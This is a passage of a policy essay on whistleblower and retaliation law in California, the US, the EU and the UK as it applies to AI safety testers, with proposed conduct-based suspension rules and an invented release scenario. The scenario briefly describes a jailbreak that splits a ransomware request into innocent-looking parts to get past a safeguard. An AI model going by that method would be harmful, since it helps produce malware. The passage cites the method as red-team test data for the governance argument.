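The tester's motives don't matter either. CACI (2012), the state's standard instructions for civil juries, tells jurors to consider the content of a disclosure rather than the reason for making it. Section 1102.5 could therefore protect a tester who reports a real violation to block a rival's project, but not one who sincerely worries without a reasonable basis. LawAI found a related problem in SB 53, which lets covered employees use the company's anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief.

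Routine complaints are less likely to be protected. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (Davis, 2005), a California appeal court considered the case of a school principal who had asked for more staff to keep her campus safe after someone assaulted a student. The court held that her request was not whistleblowing because she hadn't shown that she believed she was reporting a violation of the law. It worried about creating "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'" out of ordinary workplace communication. California has since extended section 1102.5 to internal reports by private employees, but a tester who only asks for two more weeks of testing could still be unprotected for the same reason.

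Protection also depends on who receives the objection. Neither California law lists an outside evaluator such as METR among the people to whom an employee may report, so the laws may not cover the contacts that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed say led to their dismissals. Section 1102.5 also doesn't stop an employer from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

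These laws would make it hard for a California company to adopt a formal penalty for objecting. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from adopting policies that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures or retaliate against them for it. A written rule removing safety staff from their roles for opposing a release would therefore be illegal, at least where it applied to protected objections. The company would have to exempt those, so the penalty could apply only to objections that are merely cautious or wrong.

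### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for the San Francisco Public Press, found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 had restricted who could claim protection and what they could report. The Signals Network, a whistleblower group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper the narrower definition was "concerning". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* made a similar criticism.

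According to the California State Assembly, three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended the compromise, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly against companies would go "really high". He also wanted to protect trade secrets. The amendments addressed the worry about opportunists by excluding groups of people and types of danger, so they also excluded contractors with excellent evidence.

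Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "very bold new step" because it protected reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. The newspaper replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already did this. Wiener also said he thought the law protected employees who spoke up before any harm occurred, and he seems to be right. Winshell's article claims that someone must usually have been hurt already, but this confuses two parts of the law. Most of the definition of a "critical safety incident" involves past harm, and that definition helps determine who is a covered employee. But covered employees may report, among other things, a danger from a "foreseeable" catastrophe.

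### Whether a move on full pay counts as harm

The company could argue that it hasn't harmed the tester, since her salary is the same. The school district made this argument in *Patten*. After Colleen Patten refused to sign blank forms for transferring public money, the district moved her from a struggling junior high school with about 1,000 students to a selective one with about 240. Her wages, benefits and official duties would have stayed the same, and the trial court dismissed her claim.

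The appeal court revived Patten's case. Under its test, a change must materially affect the terms and conditions of employment, which includes harming someone's chances of promotion. Patten was a relatively young principal, and running a small school full of high achievers might not help her career. In a later decision, available on FindLaw, the Ninth Circuit applied section 1102.5 to an Equinox employee who had reported possibly fraudulent membership charges. The court held that a jury could count her reassignment to another location as harm.

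The tester would therefore want to show what she lost besides money. She may no longer be able to see the test results, publish research or build the record she needs for a senior safety job. But product work at an AI company can be an excellent career move, and *Patten* cites an earlier ruling that a transfer to a comparable position doesn't count as harm. A short suspension on full pay might be too minor to count as retaliation, though one lasting months would be easier to challenge.

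US federal discrimination law has a test that is easier to meet. Sheila White drove a forklift for a railway company and complained of sexual harassment. The company moved her to harder work on the tracks and later suspended her without pay for 37 days before reinstating her with back pay. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld her claim. It ruled that retaliation includes any employer action that might well dissuade a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint of discrimination. The back pay didn't cancel the harm, because a month without wages could deter many people.

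The Ninth Circuit's *10.12 Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” in Retaliation Cases*, guidance for juries in western states, says that even a sideways transfer may count as an adverse employment action. But it applies to complaints under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act on discrimination at work. In *Patten*, the court explicitly refused to use this kind of test for section 1102.5. A Californian tester could therefore find it easier to prove harm from a transfer after complaining about sexual harassment than after complaining about a biological weapon.

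### Proving why the company moved her

Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a memo. They might say that the product team was short of staff, or that the tester was hard to work with. The tester may still win a retaliation claim even if she accepts that these were real reasons.

In the leading California case, Wallen Lawson claimed that his supervisor at PPG, a paint manufacturer, had told him to tint slow-selling paint in colours customers hadn't ordered, so that a shop would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's ethics hotline. He was also missing sales targets, and PPG dismissed him some months later. A federal court rejected his retaliation claim because he hadn't shown that the company's stated reason for dismissing him was a pretext.

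Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained for the California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test. The employee only has to show that the whistleblowing was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, even if the employer also had legitimate reasons. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

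An executive's email complaining about the tester's memo might be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence, such as a staffing plan from before the memo that already had her moving to the product team. Even if she did break a company rule, that may not be enough unless the company can show that it treats others who break the rule the same way. Unlike outsiders, she could use the lawsuit to obtain the records for that comparison.

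Federal law takes a similar approach to people who report fraud against shareholders. Trevor Murray worked at the bank UBS and had to certify that his research was independent. He told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to distort it, and the bank later dismissed him. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that he didn't have to prove UBS acted with retaliatory intent, meaning ill will toward him. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* records a vote of 9–0.

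The ruling would help an employee whose manager meant well. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that it made no difference if UBS thought Murray would be happier in a job where he didn't have to certify research. Good intentions might also fail to protect a manager who sincerely thought the tester would find product work less stressful after her objection. But Murray still had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, and in 2025 an appeal court threw out the jury's verdict in his favour because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely.

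*Murray* interprets the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly covers publicly traded companies and their contractors. A memo about pathogens wouldn't be protected unless it also showed something like the company deceiving its shareholders about the safeguard. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard of proof, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), but each covers only a particular subject.

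### What the tester could win

The most useful remedy for the tester might be a quick court order returning her to the safety team. Under SB 53, a court must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. When deciding on temporary relief, the court must consider whether her removal might frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated misconduct. Even a fast court would struggle to act before a launch only a week away.

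Section 1102.5 allows a penalty of at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is only 0.002% of the revenue at which SB 53 starts to treat a developer as large. By comparison, a company that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. LawAI says the tester could also sue for damages, but Tech Policy Press expects disputes over what SB 53 allows because the law doesn't mention compensation for losses. If she stays on full pay, she may not have lost much money.

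SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI dismissed Devin Kim, so that case will probably depend on older laws.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would probably cover the tester better than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to a committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) doesn't list it among enacted laws, and later that month Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) still urged legislators to improve it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

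The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, whether they tell a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The bill names suspension as a form of retaliation and uses the contributing-factor test. An employee who won could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

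Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify an important weakness. The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, and doesn't define an appropriate response. The tester's employer could say that it had read her memo, held a meeting and added a warning to the model. She would then have to prove both that the danger existed and that this response was inadequate.

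Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 wouldn't by itself qualify for protection. Staff of independent evaluators that test models without a paid contract might have no protection against the AI company. The bill also doesn't protect people who refuse to take part in something illegal. California's section 1102.5 does, but it wouldn't help an engineer who refused to work on a legal launch, so an AI company could discipline that engineer with less legal risk than it could discipline the tester.

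### The European Union

EU law has a much longer list of forbidden punishments. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states had to write into their own laws, prohibits suspension, dismissal, demotion, "transfer of duties", changes of workplace, pay cuts, bad performance reviews and ostracism. If the tester worked in Paris, the company would struggle to argue that only a loss of salary counts as retaliation.

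She would also have less to prove in court. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The company then has to prove that it had properly justified grounds. In California, she would first have to show that the transfer was connected to her memo.

Her motive does not matter under the directive, but she must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly make false reports, which may discourage some of the lying that undermined protection in the Hamburg experiment. Using the company's official reporting channel would be safer for her, since the directive less clearly covers an argument in a release meeting.

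The directive protects reports of actual or very likely breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment appears not to have changed the whistleblowing clause. But an employee who finds that a recruitment tool doesn't meet the postponed requirements can't yet report that as a breach.

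The delay matters less to the tester, because the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Their developers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. She could argue that releasing a model with a safeguard that fails one time in ten breaches this duty. The duty is quite vague, though, and the company would reply that this failure rate was acceptable given its other safeguards.

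### The United Kingdom

British workers have a right not to suffer any "detriment" because they made a protected disclosure. A detriment is treatment that a reasonable worker would or might see as a disadvantage, even if it costs them no money. Moving a safety tester to product work on full pay could easily qualify if she reasonably valued her safety role, but an unjustified sense of grievance would not be enough.

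The employer has to show why it acted. The tester wins if her disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the decision to move her. If the company dismissed her, the test for unfair dismissal would be stricter, because the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal.

Until 2013 a disclosure also had to be made in good faith, so an employer could defeat a claim based on a true report by showing that the worker had an ulterior motive. Parliament replaced that requirement with a reasonable belief that the disclosure was in the public interest. A tribunal can still cut compensation by up to 25% if the worker acted in bad faith. This compromise keeps the protection for workers who object opportunistically, but they may get less money.

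British law also protects more objections to lawful releases than section 1102.5 does. It protects a worker who discloses information tending to show that the health or safety of any individual is "likely to be endangered", whether or not anyone is breaking the law. Danger to one person is enough, compared with more than 50 under SB 53, so British law could easily cover a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice.

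The tester should still include her evidence. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts, so "the safeguard failed in one test out of ten" is much safer than "this model isn't ready". A tribunal's treatment of a small chance of an enormous disaster is harder to predict. In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same part of the law to mean more probable than not. But the law refers to someone being endangered, and people can be in danger even when they will probably escape unhurt.

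### Dangerous releases that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues observe that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the thirteen people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Laws such as SB 53 have only partly closed this gap.

| Law | The company skipped a test that its framework requires | The release is legal but too dangerous |
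|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected if the framework is binding under SB 53 | Not protected |
| California, SB 53 | Protected for covered employees | Protected for covered employees if the risk is catastrophic |
| US, Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected only if it involves fraud or breaks securities rules | Not protected |
| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Protected if it breaks federal law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
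| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Protected if it also breaches the AI Act or another listed law | Generally not protected |
| UK, Employment Rights Act | Protected if it breaches a legal obligation | Protected if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered |

The gap affects some plausible objections. A Californian tester might warn that a model will help human criminals steal $5 billion, or that it will encourage dozens of vulnerable users to harm themselves in separate incidents. Neither would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. If the company had followed its framework and broken no other law, it could probably openly move her to product work because of her warning. New York's general whistleblower law, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, would probably protect a tester there who gave the warning about self-harm.

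One reason to leave some of the gap open is that safety staff disagree with managers about legal risks every week. If every disagreement gave them a possible legal claim, it would be hard to reassign anyone, as the *Patten* court feared. But a gap this wide encourages testers to describe their worries as legal violations or mass-casualty events, because a tester who thinks there is a moderate chance of moderate harm and says so gets the least protection.

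### Why MPs have no similar claim

A British MP who loses the whip can't use these laws against the party, because MPs are not its employees. Voters elect them to public office, and an independent body pays their salaries from public money.

A party's rule book can form a contract with its members, so an MP might be able to sue if the party ignored its own procedures. Such a claim would be about the procedures rather than any right to disagree. Courts are also reluctant to interfere in parliamentary business, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents them from questioning what MPs say and do in Parliament's proceedings.

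The Labour whips could therefore tell reporters that they had suspended four MPs for repeatedly breaking the whip. If a company gave a similar reason for removing a safety researcher whose objections the law protected, it would be admitting that her objections contributed to the decision, which is one of the hardest parts of her case to prove.

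## Rules that could separate misconduct from objection

A company that removed a safety researcher for objecting might break the law, and it would probably hear fewer warnings even if the removal were legal. To discipline safety staff without these problems, it needs to define misconduct in advance and have someone not involved in the launch decide whether it occurred. These rules would deter fewer opportunists than a penalty for objecting, but they would silence far fewer people with good evidence. They would do little to stop an unsafe release, so the company would still need to penalise managers who bypass the safety review and to answer objections in writing.

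### Comparing five designs

A company has at least five options. It could remove people from the safety team for objecting, or suspend them only for misconduct it has defined beforehand. It could take someone off a single release (recusal). It could remove people who bypass the safety review, including managers. Or it could remove nobody, record every objection, and answer each one in writing.

| Design | Does it deter unsafe releases? | Does it deter opportunists? | Does it silence good-faith objections? | How easily can managers abuse it? |
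|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for objecting | No, it suppresses warnings | Some of them | Often | Very easily |
| Suspension for defined misconduct | Only if the misconduct would have hidden a danger | Only those who lie or leak | Sometimes, if the rules are vague | By enforcing the rules only against critics |
| Recusal from one release | Rarely | Some of them | Sometimes | Easily, since they need not prove wrongdoing |
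| Removal for bypassing review | Yes, if the review is demanding | No | Rarely | By weakening the review |
| Written answers and no removal | Somewhat | Slightly | Rarely | By giving empty answers |

Nobody has tested these designs against each other at an AI company, so the ratings are judgements based on the models and on experience in other workplaces.

Removal for objecting is the worst of these rules. By the break-even calculation, it is worthwhile mainly when a missed hazard does little more harm than a needless delay, and a manager who wants to abuse it needs no evidence beyond the objector's memo. Its one advantage over a conduct rule is that it can deter opportunists who break no rules, such as a researcher who opposes every launch to look principled. Under a conduct rule, the company would have to tolerate that researcher's memos, although it could refuse to reopen a decision without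 new evidence.

Recusal is gentler. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a personal interest, and a company could ask the same of a tester who has accepted a job with a competitor. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But recusal has to apply to people who favour the launch as well, since a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has at least as clear a conflict as the tester. If a strong opinion about the model counted as a conflict, managers could recuse any critic for the two weeks that mattered most.

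Of these designs, only a penalty for bypassing safety review is aimed directly at unsafe releases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) pointed out that a company might break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol. SB 53 has since required large developers to follow their published frameworks, but that requirement doesn't cover smaller developers or unpublished procedures. The penalty has to cover managers because they are usually the ones who can skip a review.

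Colleagues might protect a manager who did this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on groups behaving dishonestly when they share a reward, and warns that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be one. It suggests anonymous reporting, bonuses for following safety rules and penalties for breaking them.

The company also writes the procedure, so it can avoid the penalty by weakening the procedure. LawAI raised a similar problem with a draft of the California report, arguing that if the law protected whistleblowers only when a company had violated its own policies, companies would have a reason to adopt weaker ones. Requiring the board to approve any changes to the procedure would help, as would banning changes for a release already under way.

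Written answers take little effort and are hard to use against anyone. OpenAI has already promised part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its commitment to document relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. But the group could explain its decision without mentioning a particular tester's results. In a useful answer, the company would tell the tester which results it accepts, why it is going ahead anyway, and what evidence would change its mind.

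Company lawyers may dislike this idea. *Third-party compliance reviews* notes that if a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond appropriately, evidence of this may establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Managers might therefore discourage people from putting objections in writing, but the same risk gives them a good reason to deal properly with the written objections they receive.

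### How far OpenAI's policy goes

OpenAI already separates misconduct from disagreement about safety, at least in its written policy. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a much longer version of its 2024 policy, covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include inadequate safeguards and gaps in the launch process, so it covers objections to legal releases. Good faith means a reasonable belief that a concern needs more attention. Anyone who knowingly raises a false concern loses protection.

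The policy's examples of retaliation include reducing someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. Moving a tester to a product team because she had objected would therefore probably violate the policy, even if she kept her full pay. Misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, improper access to systems, and intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies. This list is a fairly good basis for a conduct rule, and it could cover managers who skip tests as well as researchers who leak them.

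OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, but when the report is a safety concern, its compliance team only checks, with help from experts, whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end there. Otherwise the team may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This is a reasonable job for a compliance team, which probably can't tell whether a safeguard is good enough, but it doesn't guarantee the tester an answer to her argument.

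The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its criticisms with the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, and found that it at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies. But AIWI found no way to appeal, no information on how well the system was working, and little evidence that the compliance team was independent of executives.

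The new policy was about eight months old when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Its broad definition of retaliation didn't settle whether the company had retaliated. The policy promises fair treatment to people under investigation but doesn't give them a right to see the allegation in writing or challenge the result. After an investigation, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then agrees on any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The policy doesn't specify whether that manager could also be responsible for a launch the employee had opposed.

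### The parts of a conduct-based suspension

A fairer version would need at least eight parts. Several correct problems with how Labour suspended its rebels, and others come from recent proposals for AI whistleblowing.

The *trigger* is a written list of misconduct that the company gives to staff before it accuses anyone. It could include falsifying or hiding test results, deliberately or recklessly giving restricted information to someone not allowed to have it, and sabotaging a test or a launch. It should also state that objecting, turning out to be wrong and refusing to approve a release are not misconduct. Labour never explained how many breaches of discipline were too many, or why most of its 2025 rebels kept the whip.

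The company also has to tell staff what they may share with outside evaluators, as Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do. This guidance needs to be very specific. Less than three weeks after Apollo Research announced its assessment of OpenAI's models, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If the organisations that negotiated an agreement can disagree about its scope, an individual researcher could easily misunderstand it.

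Permission to talk to evaluators should also begin well before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The *decision-maker* should not be responsible for the launch or work for anyone who is. Labour's chief whip had to win votes and could also suspend MPs who voted against the party line. A company could avoid this conflict of interest by giving the decision to a three-person panel that reports to the board. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) similarly recommends that internal reporting channels be independent of executives and company lawyers.

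One possible candidate at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation, a nonprofit, says the committee oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its assessors can take disputes about access or redactions directly to this committee. AIWI found no similar route for staff in OpenAI's policy.

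However, the committee may be too busy or too poorly informed to investigate personnel disputes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, warned that the nonprofit might lack the staff and access to oversee the company. The panel would therefore need its own investigator and the right to see personnel records.

*Notice and reply* means telling the accused person in writing which rule they allegedly broke, when and how, and giving them about three working days to respond. This gives them a chance to correct mistakes, such as being blamed for a memo somebody else sent. Maskell learned of her suspension in a short meeting, and the three OpenAI researchers say the company never put the allegation about a board-level memo to them.

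The suspension should last for a short fixed term, perhaps ten working days at most for a first breach. The panel could extend it only with evidence of another breach. When Labour suspended four MPs in 2025, it set no end date. Someone who sold the company's secrets would still face dismissal, but only after the panel had heard the case.

*Pay and equity* should continue throughout the suspension. MPs who lose the whip keep their salaries, which is one of the better features of that system. At an AI company, equity may be as important as salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If an engineer's shares vested every three months, missing one vesting date could cost $60,000 to $80,000. Keeping suspended staff employed would also help foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends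 on the job.

At the end of the term, the person should *return automatically* to the same job, with the same access. Otherwise, managers could turn a two-week suspension into a permanent removal by delaying the paperwork. Labour's suspensions ended with a review instead, which kept some rebels out for at least a year. OpenAI's compliance team may already contact people about a month after some investigations to ask whether anyone has retaliated against them, and it could do the same for people who return from suspension.

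An *appeal* would go to someone who had not taken part in the decision, such as an outside arbitrator. MPs have almost nothing like this. Most appeals would probably outlast such a short suspension, but a successful one could still clear the person's record and require the company to reconsider a release it had approved in their absence.

Lastly, the company should publish how many people it accused and suspended, how many of them had recently objected to a release, how many were managers, and how many won on appeal. Readers could then compare cases, as they can at Westminster using public voting records. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* describes a campaign by AIWI and its allies asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first, and later to publish reports on how their whistleblowing systems perform. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*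 reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics. A company with only two or three cases a year might have to combine several years of figures so that readers couldn't identify anyone.

The company should also put these rules in employment contracts. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, because many American contracts let the employer dismiss people at will. Official dissent channels can have the same weakness. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes such channels for a government-led AI project, but reports that a US federal agency called whistleblower law's protection of people who use them "untested".

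### One invented release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model. Its published framework allows the safeguard against writing ransomware to fail in at most 2% of tests. Two weeks before the launch, Ruth, a researcher, finds that it fails in 8% of tests (40 of 500) when she splits her request into several innocent-looking parts. She objects in writing. Owen, the product manager, thinks few criminals would bother with her method.

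On Wednesday 10 March, Ruth sends her results to an outside evaluator. The company has approved the evaluator and allows Ruth to talk to it. But her file includes a page the evaluator isn't allowed to see, about how the company trained the model. Ruth notices the next morning and tells the security team, and the evaluator deletes the page. On Friday, Owen accuses her of leaking restricted information and asks the company to remove her from the release.

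Without any special rules, the company could dismiss Ruth that afternoon and truthfully announce that she had mishandled sensitive information.

Under a conduct-based suspension, the security team can immediately block Ruth's access to the training documents, but not to the model, her test results or the release meetings. The panel sends her the allegation in writing on Friday. She replies on Tuesday that the testing software adds the page automatically and that she reported the mistake as soon as she saw it.

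The panel checks the company's records and finds that 11 other people sent out the same page in the past six months. Nobody accused them, and none had objected to the launch. On 18 March the panel decides that her mistake was neither deliberate nor reckless. She gets her access back, and the company fixes the software. Owen faces no penalty for his accusation, because she had disclosed the page.

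Meanwhile, two other testers repeat Ruth's experiment. The safeguard fails in 33 of 500 tests, or 6.6%. This is a little better than her result but still more than three times the limit, so the company has to improve the safeguard before the launch. If Owen released the model on Monday anyway, he would bypass the safety review and go before the same panel, with the same rights to notice, reply and appeal.

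If the framework had no fixed limit, the chief executive could instead decide that Ruth's method was too unusual to worry about and release the model, as long as the chief executive answered her objection in writing. Ruth would keep her job because the rules protect her from punishment for disagreeing, but they don't give her a veto.

The case would also change if the security team had told Ruth in writing not to send the page and she had sent it anyway because she thought the evaluator needed it. This would be a deliberate breach despite her good intentions, and the panel could suspend her for ten working days. A colleague who understood her tests would take over the objection, and the company couldn't approve the release until that colleague had received a written answer. If Ruth thought the page revealed a danger the company was hiding, she could have taken it to the board or, under many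 whistleblower laws, to a public authority.

### Objections to a conduct rule

The most serious problem is that managers can still use a conduct rule as a pretext for punishing staff who object. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three researchers accused OpenAI of doing this, and OpenAI denied it. Putting the grounds for suspension in writing doesn't solve this if the rules are so strict that nearly everyone breaks one each year.

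Ganz and Koch recommend a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation, as under California's SB 497. A company could adopt this presumption for its own panel. Anyone who accused a recent objector would then have to show that the company would have treated other people the same way. That would be very difficult in Ruth's case, because 11 colleagues sent out the same page. Ganz and Koch also want managers who retaliate to face criminal penalties, because a large company can treat compensation as a business expense.

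The panel would also have to ask how the company discovered the breach. If managers search only their critics' email, they will find only their critics' mistakes, and everyone else will wrongly appear to follow the rules. The panel could refuse to consider evidence from a search that began because someone had objected. Such conduct rules would make a pretext harder to use, but a patient manager could still wait 91 days, and a real breach would sometimes go unpunished.

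Even a short, paid suspension can keep a critic out of a release decision. Suppose a company releases six models a year and spends the ten working days before each release deciding whether to go ahead. In a year of 250 working days, a ten-day suspension that started at random would have a 46% chance of overlapping with one of these periods (6 × 19 ÷ 250). Honest companies would therefore often suspend people at suspicious-looking times, which would make it easy for a dishonest company to claim a coincidence.

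The company could delay most suspensions until it had decided on the release, but not those of people who had falsified results or might leak more secrets. Someone who had broken a rule might then object to a launch just to postpone the penalty, though they would gain only a few days. If a suspension couldn't wait, a colleague would have to take over the objection, as in Ruth's case. This is a poor substitute when only one person really understands the problem.

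Managers may reply that confidentiality is too important to allow all this procedure. A company can't recover its model once a spy has copied it, and a leaked security flaw could help criminals before anyone fixes it. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

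The company is right to worry about secrets, and it can protect them before it punishes anyone. The security team can block access to particular files within minutes, while the panel takes a few days to decide whether the person did anything wrong. Staff also need somewhere safe to take confidential evidence. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its public report, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. Employees would have less reason to leak if they had a similar right to show the committee everything.

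Protecting staff who object might also protect people who are bad at their jobs. In the Hamburg experiment, less productive employees made many false reports when reporting protected them from dismissal. Under a 90-day presumption, a careless tester could stay protected all year by objecting every three months.

But the presumption only requires the company to prove its case. If a tester's manager had recorded three serious errors in her work before she objected, the company could show the panel those records and how it had treated others who made similar errors. Its case would be weaker if her bad reviews began the week after her objection. OpenAI's policy exempts "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The exemption is necessary, but it also gives the company an obvious way to disguise retaliation, so an outsider should check any bad review that follows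 an objection.

If managers let people object freely and then judge them by whether they turned out to be right, a good objector can look worse because the company took her advice. Suppose a tester objects to ten releases, four of which would do serious harm. If the company ignores her every time, all four do that harm and she scores four out of ten. If it stops those four and releases the other six, nothing goes wrong and she scores zero out of six, because the harm she helped prevent isn't counted.

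Outcomes are also a bad test of warnings about unlikely disasters, because most such warnings will seem wrong even if the tester judged the odds correctly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a better proposal for these cases, which would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. The tester's protection would depend on what she knew when she spoke, rather than on what happened afterwards.

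A company could instead judge objectors on predictions it can check. Ruth predicted that the safeguard would fail in about 8% of tests, and her colleagues found 6.6%, which is good evidence that she tests carefully. Managers could reasonably give more weight to her next warning. They shouldn't use the accuracy of predictions to decide whom to remove, because testers who knew they might lose their jobs over a wrong prediction would report only the dangers they were sure of.
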